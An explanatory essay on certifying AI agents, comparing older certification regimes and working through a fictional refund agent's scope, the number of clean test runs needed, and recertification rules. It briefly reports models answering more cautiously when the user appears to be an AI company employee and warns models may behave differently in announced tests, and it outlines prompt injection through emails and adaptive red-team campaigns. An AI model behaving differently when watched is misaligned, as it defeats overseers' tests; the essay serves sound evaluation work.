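Federal testers who have a month with each model can't use every method of older certification regimes, and some of those methods wouldn't suit AI even with more time. The table compares seven regimes.

| Regime | Scope of a pass | Trust in the maker | Defence against gaming | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khronos (graphics drivers) | A family of similar products and one version of the tests | High: the maker runs the tests and judges its own updates | Competitors read the logs, and anyone can rerun the public tests | Khronos can enforce its trademark, but old passes survive new tests |
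| Bluetooth SIG | The features that the maker lists | High: the maker declares the features and keeps most records | Random audits and tests without notice | Fees, suspension and removal from a database that customs officers use |
| Wi-Fi Alliance | Mainly whether the product works with other devices | Low for new products, higher for modified ones | Independent laboratories test samples | New tests for new products, while old ones keep the logo |
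| SPEC (computer speed) | One disclosed computer and compiler | High: the maker measures its own speed | Full disclosure and a ban on tuning for the benchmark alone | A note or a "non-compliant" mark on the result |
| Common Criteria | The evaluated part, under stated assumptions | Medium: the maker often chooses the scope and always the laboratory | Government staff review the laboratory's work | Often expiry, and under EUCC also suspension or withdrawal |
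| FIPS 140 (cryptography) | A module inside a boundary that the maker draws | Medium, for the same reasons | A server generates new questions for each test | NIST can revoke a certificate, but not for a fault outside the boundary |
| Energy Star since 2011 | Energy use | Low: a certification body approves the results | Yearly retests of some certified models | Loss of the label |

These regimes mostly trust makers where a failure does little harm or users notice it quickly. But several of the worst failures, such as the attack on IBM's bank card, happened outside the tested scope, so stricter testing within that scope wouldn't have helped. *SoK* (2026), a classification of Common Criteria failures by an experienced evaluator, also lists scoping decisions among the causes.

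### Four differences between AI models and other products

Nobody can write a complete specification of how an AI model should behave. An angry customer email has many acceptable replies, whereas AES encryption has one correct output for each input. A developer can still write some exact rules that a laboratory can test, such as a refund limit. The remaining requirements call for judgement, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that the field has no generally accepted criteria detailed enough for auditors to use.

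Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) partly get around this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* by assessing how an organisation built its system as well as what the system does. They interview everyone from managers to users and grade the answers against a list of good practices. When they tried the method on a company's document-sorting tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing aid, they found problems specific to each system, but they say the method needs more validation.

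The same input can also give different outputs. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, a server that processes requests in groups may round numbers slightly differently depending on the group, which can change the word chosen when two are nearly tied. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) found that regrouping requests to an unchanged model altered the substance of 11–21% of its open-ended replies. If a model fails on a certain prompt half the time, a tester who tries the prompt once has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and one who tries it five times has about a 3% chance. A certificate for AI therefore has to state a failure rate instead of the pass that is enough for a graphics driver.

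Models and the software around them change within weeks, and engineers can't easily predict what a change will affect. Bluetooth SIG lets makers decide which tests to repeat, which would be risky for AI. When Usama and Qadir trained models further on one subject or policy, only about 7–36% of the decisions that changed were within the intended area. One medical update changed 9.9% of a model's answers on other subjects. The model's accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only average accuracy would have seen a small improvement.

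Finally, harm depends on tools, users and safeguards outside the model. A model that invents a refund does no damage when it is writing a short story, but it costs money if it controls a payment system. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, point out that this complicates any finding about a model's "inherent risk". They want evaluators to inspect the model's internal workings, which may reveal dangerous abilities that don't show up in a particular application, but the risk from those abilities still depends on how the model is used.

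Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks but changed who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an AI company employee. The effects were small on average, but they suggest that an evaluator should also test from ordinary customer accounts.

### Features that carry over

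A precise scope statement takes little effort to write and suits AI well, because evaluation results depend so much on the model's version and the setting. A public register of certified products would also work. Customers could look up an agent's exact version, as customs officers do with Bluetooth products, but the register would only help if customers refused to buy unlisted versions.

Surveillance may be easier for AI models than for physical goods. A certification body can test what customers get by opening an ordinary customer account, rather than buying a product from a shop. It should do this without telling the developer, since both the developer and the model could behave differently in an announced test.

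A server that generates new tests, like the one for FIPS 140, can be used to test AI models on narrow tasks. For example, it could generate a customer's order and apply the shop's refund policy to determine whether the customer should get money back.

Self-declaration could be enough for low-risk uses. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the European CE mark, which combines self-declaration with outside checks. The maker tests the product against shared standards, keeps technical records and accepts legal responsibility, while an accredited outside body has to examine high-risk products. Boeing shows what can go wrong if a regulator delegates too much. By the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts on the regulator's behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who did this work reported undue pressure from management. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. AI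 developers racing to release a model probably face similar pressure.

Penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system with its owner's permission, also fits AI models. It doesn't need a complete specification, only agreement on what counts as a break-in. Testers can combine several small weaknesses that a checklist would treat separately. But if they fail to get in, a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

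Inherited certificates are much less suitable, because a model may behave very differently with new instructions or tools, whereas a Wi-Fi chip does roughly the same job in two laptops. An agent's maker could use the model developer's test results to decide where to look for problems, but would still have to test the finished agent. Food safety offers a better pattern. Dairy farmers test raw milk, processing plants test it again on arrival, and officials sample products along the supply chain, so a later check can catch what an earlier one missed. Similarly, the model's developer, the agent's maker and the business using the agent could each run their own tests.

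Competitor review would be the hardest to copy, because AI test logs may contain trade secrets or dangerous information.

### A certificate for a refund agent

An imaginary company sells ReturnDesk, an AI agent that answers refund requests by email for online furniture shops. It reads the customer's message, looks up the order and either issues a refund or explains why it can't. A useful certificate might have the following scope.

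| Item | Scope statement |
|---|---|
| Product | ReturnDesk 3.2, for refund requests sent by email in English to US furniture shops |
| Model | The supplier's version of 4 November 2026, with the listed settings |
| System instructions | Version 17. Shops may change only their name and the return period, from 14 to 60 days |
| Tools | Reads orders and refunds up to $200 to the original card. It has no web access and can't change a customer's details |
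| Safeguards | The payment server rejects larger refunds and second refunds on the same order. A log records every action |
| Failures counted | Any refund that the shop's policy forbids, and any disclosure of another customer's data |
| Threats covered | Customers who lie, and outsiders who hide instructions to the agent in emails or attachments |
| Threats excluded | Dishonest shop staff, stolen email accounts, and break-ins at the model's supplier or the payment server |
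| Not assessed | Politeness, bias, and messages in other languages |
| Expiry | Six months after issue, or earlier after certain changes |

The certificate also needs a minimum for usefulness, such as granting at least 95% of valid requests, because an agent that refused every refund would never make a forbidden one but would be useless. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act for users, recommends checking whether an agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that someone can review, which is why the listed safeguards include the log.

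AIUC-1, the existing certificate for AI agents, leaves more of the scope to the maker. Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it doesn't define "AI agent", so the maker decides what to certify and which tools and data to include. He advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. A report that refers only to "the agent" probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

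### Why 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 clean runs

Suppose the certification body wants evidence that ReturnDesk fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests. It runs the agent on n independent, randomly chosen requests and passes the agent only if it fails on none of them.

If the true failure rate is p, the probability of a clean run is 1 − p, and the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^n. The body wants an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 to have at most a 5% chance of passing:

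(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that it takes 29,956 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. In general, after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Even a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 runs, and the largest of the eight AI test suites Kaur examined had only 2,100 prompts.

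Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits for AIUC-1, says an agent has to face "thousands of adversarial prompts" before certification. If that means 3,000 and the agent handles them all correctly, the result supports a failure rate of at most about 1 in 1,000, and only for prompts of that kind.

The rule is hard on good agents. An agent that fails only once in 100,000 requests has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. Its maker will want another try, but retries make it easier for a bad agent to pass by luck. The body could instead allow one failure in a longer test of about 47,000 runs, provided it chooses that test in advance. If it extends the test only after seeing a failure, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

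Evaluators also need a way to recognise each failure. A program can compare refunds with the shop's policy, so 30,000 runs may be feasible. If a person had to spend two minutes reading each conversation, the review would take 1,000 hours. If the checker missed half the failures, a clean result would support only a failure rate below 2 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000.

Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high for some uses. If ReturnDesk handled 2,000 requests a day across all its customers, it could make a forbidden refund or reveal someone's data about once every five days. That is tolerable when the error is a $50 refund, but it wouldn't be if the agent approved medicines.

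### Situations outside the test

The calculation applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose ReturnDesk mishandles half of the messages it gets in Portuguese, and the test contains none. It could pass all 30,000 runs, and adding more English messages wouldn't reveal the problem. If a shop gets 2% of its messages in Portuguese, the agent will fail on 1% of all requests, a hundred times the rate that the test seemed to rule out.

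Here the certificate excludes other languages, so a careful buyer has some warning. The greater danger is a difference between testing and real use that nobody thought to mention. Kaur compared two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Real attacks might be more similar to the benchmark prompts, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

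The runs also have to be independent. A tester might write 1,200 scenarios and reword each one 25 times to get 30,000 runs. If the agent handles one wording correctly, it will probably handle the others too, so each rewording adds less evidence than a new scenario would. If results across wordings of a scenario have a modest correlation of 0.1, a standard correction reduces the 30,000 runs to the equivalent of about 8,800 independent ones (30,000 ÷ 3.4). If none of the runs failed, the test would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of roughly 1 in 2,900.

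Attackers don't choose messages at random, either. Someone who finds one email that fools ReturnDesk can send it to every shop that uses the agent, so a low average failure rate offers little protection. For the threats the certificate covers, the body should hire skilled testers who adapt their attacks to the agent's replies. Kaur counts such a campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages, because each message depends on the previous replies.

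To interpret a campaign that finds nothing, the body needs to know how good the testers are. It could give them a version of ReturnDesk with a planted flaw, as a regulator could do to test AI auditors. Suppose testers report a serious problem in 90% of flawed versions and 10% of sound ones. A clean campaign is then nine times as likely with a sound agent as with a flawed one. Kaur calculates that about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark would provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But a real flaw may be harder to find than the planted one.

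It also matters whether an attacker can keep partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task. In its example, the agent is tested ten times on each of four steps and fails every time. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the results support this claim for up to 169 attempts at individual steps, and possibly more. If the agent keeps each step it has completed, the results support the claim for only up to 10 attempts.

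A thief might similarly need to convince ReturnDesk that he is the customer, then that the sofa arrived broken, then that no photo is necessary. If the agent remembers what it accepted yesterday, he can work on one step at a time. The body should therefore test whether a new email starts a new conversation, and the scope statement should say whether it does. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that each step is no easier in real use than in the test, but their method doesn't check this.

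### Changes that void the certificate

The certificate should state the rules for changes from the start, so that nobody has to negotiate them after a problem. The limits below are illustrative.

| Event | Certificate | Who is told | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop changes its name or return period within the stated range | Stays valid | Nobody | None |
| New model version, settings or system instructions | Doesn't cover the new version until it passes | Certification body and shops | 30,000 new runs and one attack campaign |
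| New tool or higher refund limit | Void for the changed product | Certification body, shops and insurer | Everything, after a review of the scope |
| The maker removes or weakens a safeguard | Void at once | The same, plus the public register | Everything |
| Urgent security fix | Provisional for 14 days | Certification body and shops | 30,000 new runs before the 14 days end |
| Someone finds an attack that others can repeat | Suspended | Certification body and shops at once, and the public after a fix | The attack and variations of it, then 30,000 new runs |
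| Five or more failures in 10,000 real requests | Suspended | Certification body, shops and public register | Depends on the cause |

If ReturnDesk failed at a rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of five or more failures in 10,000 requests would be only about 0.4%. A single failure is consistent with the certificate, but the shop should still report it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes a certificate for how independently an agent can act, which the developer would have to renew when the agent or its environment changes. Under the Common Criteria, re-evaluation is slow and expensive, so makers often try to avoid it by arguing that a change is minor. ReturnDesk's maker would have less reason to do so, because a computer can repeat the 30,000 runs overnight at modest cost. The provisional status also lets a maker fix a dangerous flaw without first losing its certificate, a problem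 that arises for EUCC products that must remain identical to the tested version.

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger recertification. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications in a "change control plan", and the EU's AI Act exempts some planned changes from reassessment. Both approaches need evidence that an update changed only what the maker intended.

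Usama and Qadir propose a test of whether an update changes a model's decisions outside the area it was meant to affect. Before training, the developer commits to a description of the inputs that the update should affect. Afterwards, the old and new models answer the same questions from outside that area, and a program counts how often their decisions differ, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. When training was designed to preserve the old model's decisions, a few hundred to a few thousand questions were enough to show that some updates changed at most 5% of decisions outside the declared area. None of the updates passed on open-ended chat.

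A refund decision is simple enough for this method, but a 5% limit is far too loose for ReturnDesk's certificate. It would allow 500 changed decisions in every 10,000, and any of them could be a forbidden refund. The method would be more useful for finding which kinds of request the update affected, so the testers could focus their attacks on those.

The maker may also not know that the model has changed. Evaluators have found that model suppliers sometimes substitute a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. ReturnDesk's maker would need a contract that forbids this. It could also send the model a fixed set of questions every hour and check the answers for unusual differences.

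AIUC-1 is less strict about changes. Fin, a company that sells AI agents, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate stays valid for 12 months as long as the quarterly retests continue. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Could certification do more harm than good?

A certificate can mislead people even if every word in it is true. ReturnDesk's scope statement is a page long, but an advertisement might say only "independently certified". BSI, a large certification company, tells potential customers that AIUC-1 helps show their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough" for business use (BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). A hurried buyer could easily take this as a verdict on every use of the agent and skip other checks. That buyer would be worse off than if he had examined an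 uncertified product himself.

Explaining the scope may not be enough to prevent this. Financial auditors have long promised only "reasonable assurance", yet much of the public still believes that an audit rules out fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this the "expectations gap". If people misunderstand audits in a profession as old as accounting, they will probably misunderstand AI certificates too.

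Certificates can also shift blame. *Frontier AI Auditing* says a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court and suggest that someone else, such as the user, was at fault. This is fair if the company was careful. But British banks used the certification of card terminals against customers who disputed withdrawals, often without showing them the report. A shop that loses money through ReturnDesk could face the same argument.

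The certifier may have reasons to be generous, too. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that the company loses money if certified agents fail. The insurance is real, and *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that the coding platform Lovable's certificate came with Lloyd's underwriting. But insurance losses give an insurer no reason to guard against harms that its policy excludes.

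The best reply to these objections is that businesses are already buying AI agents, usually relying on the maker's own claims. With a narrow certificate, a shop can check that ReturnDesk passed 30,000 runs in English and that nobody tested it in Portuguese. A company also can't easily use such a certificate to escape blame. If it sells the agent to a Brazilian shop, the exclusion is evidence that it knew the agent was untested in Portuguese.

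Tiers could encourage makers to provide better evidence over time. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which draws lessons from healthcare, sustainability and security, suggests that a system without long-term evidence could get an entry-level certificate, and its maker could see what the system still needs for a higher one. But buyers may misread the tiers, as they often did with the Common Criteria when they assumed that a higher level meant a safer product.

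This reply is convincing only if the scheme prevents the most likely misuses. The certifier could forbid makers from advertising the certificate without stating its main exclusions, and the register could show each version's current status. As with the CE mark, the maker should remain legally responsible for its product. *Delegation Rights* would also require an agent's provider to accept responsibility when the agent acts outside its authorised scope or the provider makes misleading claims about compliance.

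Under those conditions, a certificate for ReturnDesk seems better than none. Its failures are easy to recognise, fairly cheap to test for and usually reversible. The case for certification is much weaker for a general model that might help someone make a biological weapon, where a single failure could be catastrophic. To support a claim that such failures happen less than once in 100,000 runs, evaluators would need about 300,000 independent runs without a failure. If the suspected rate is too low to test, Kaur recommends that evaluators say so and name the other evidence they are relying on.
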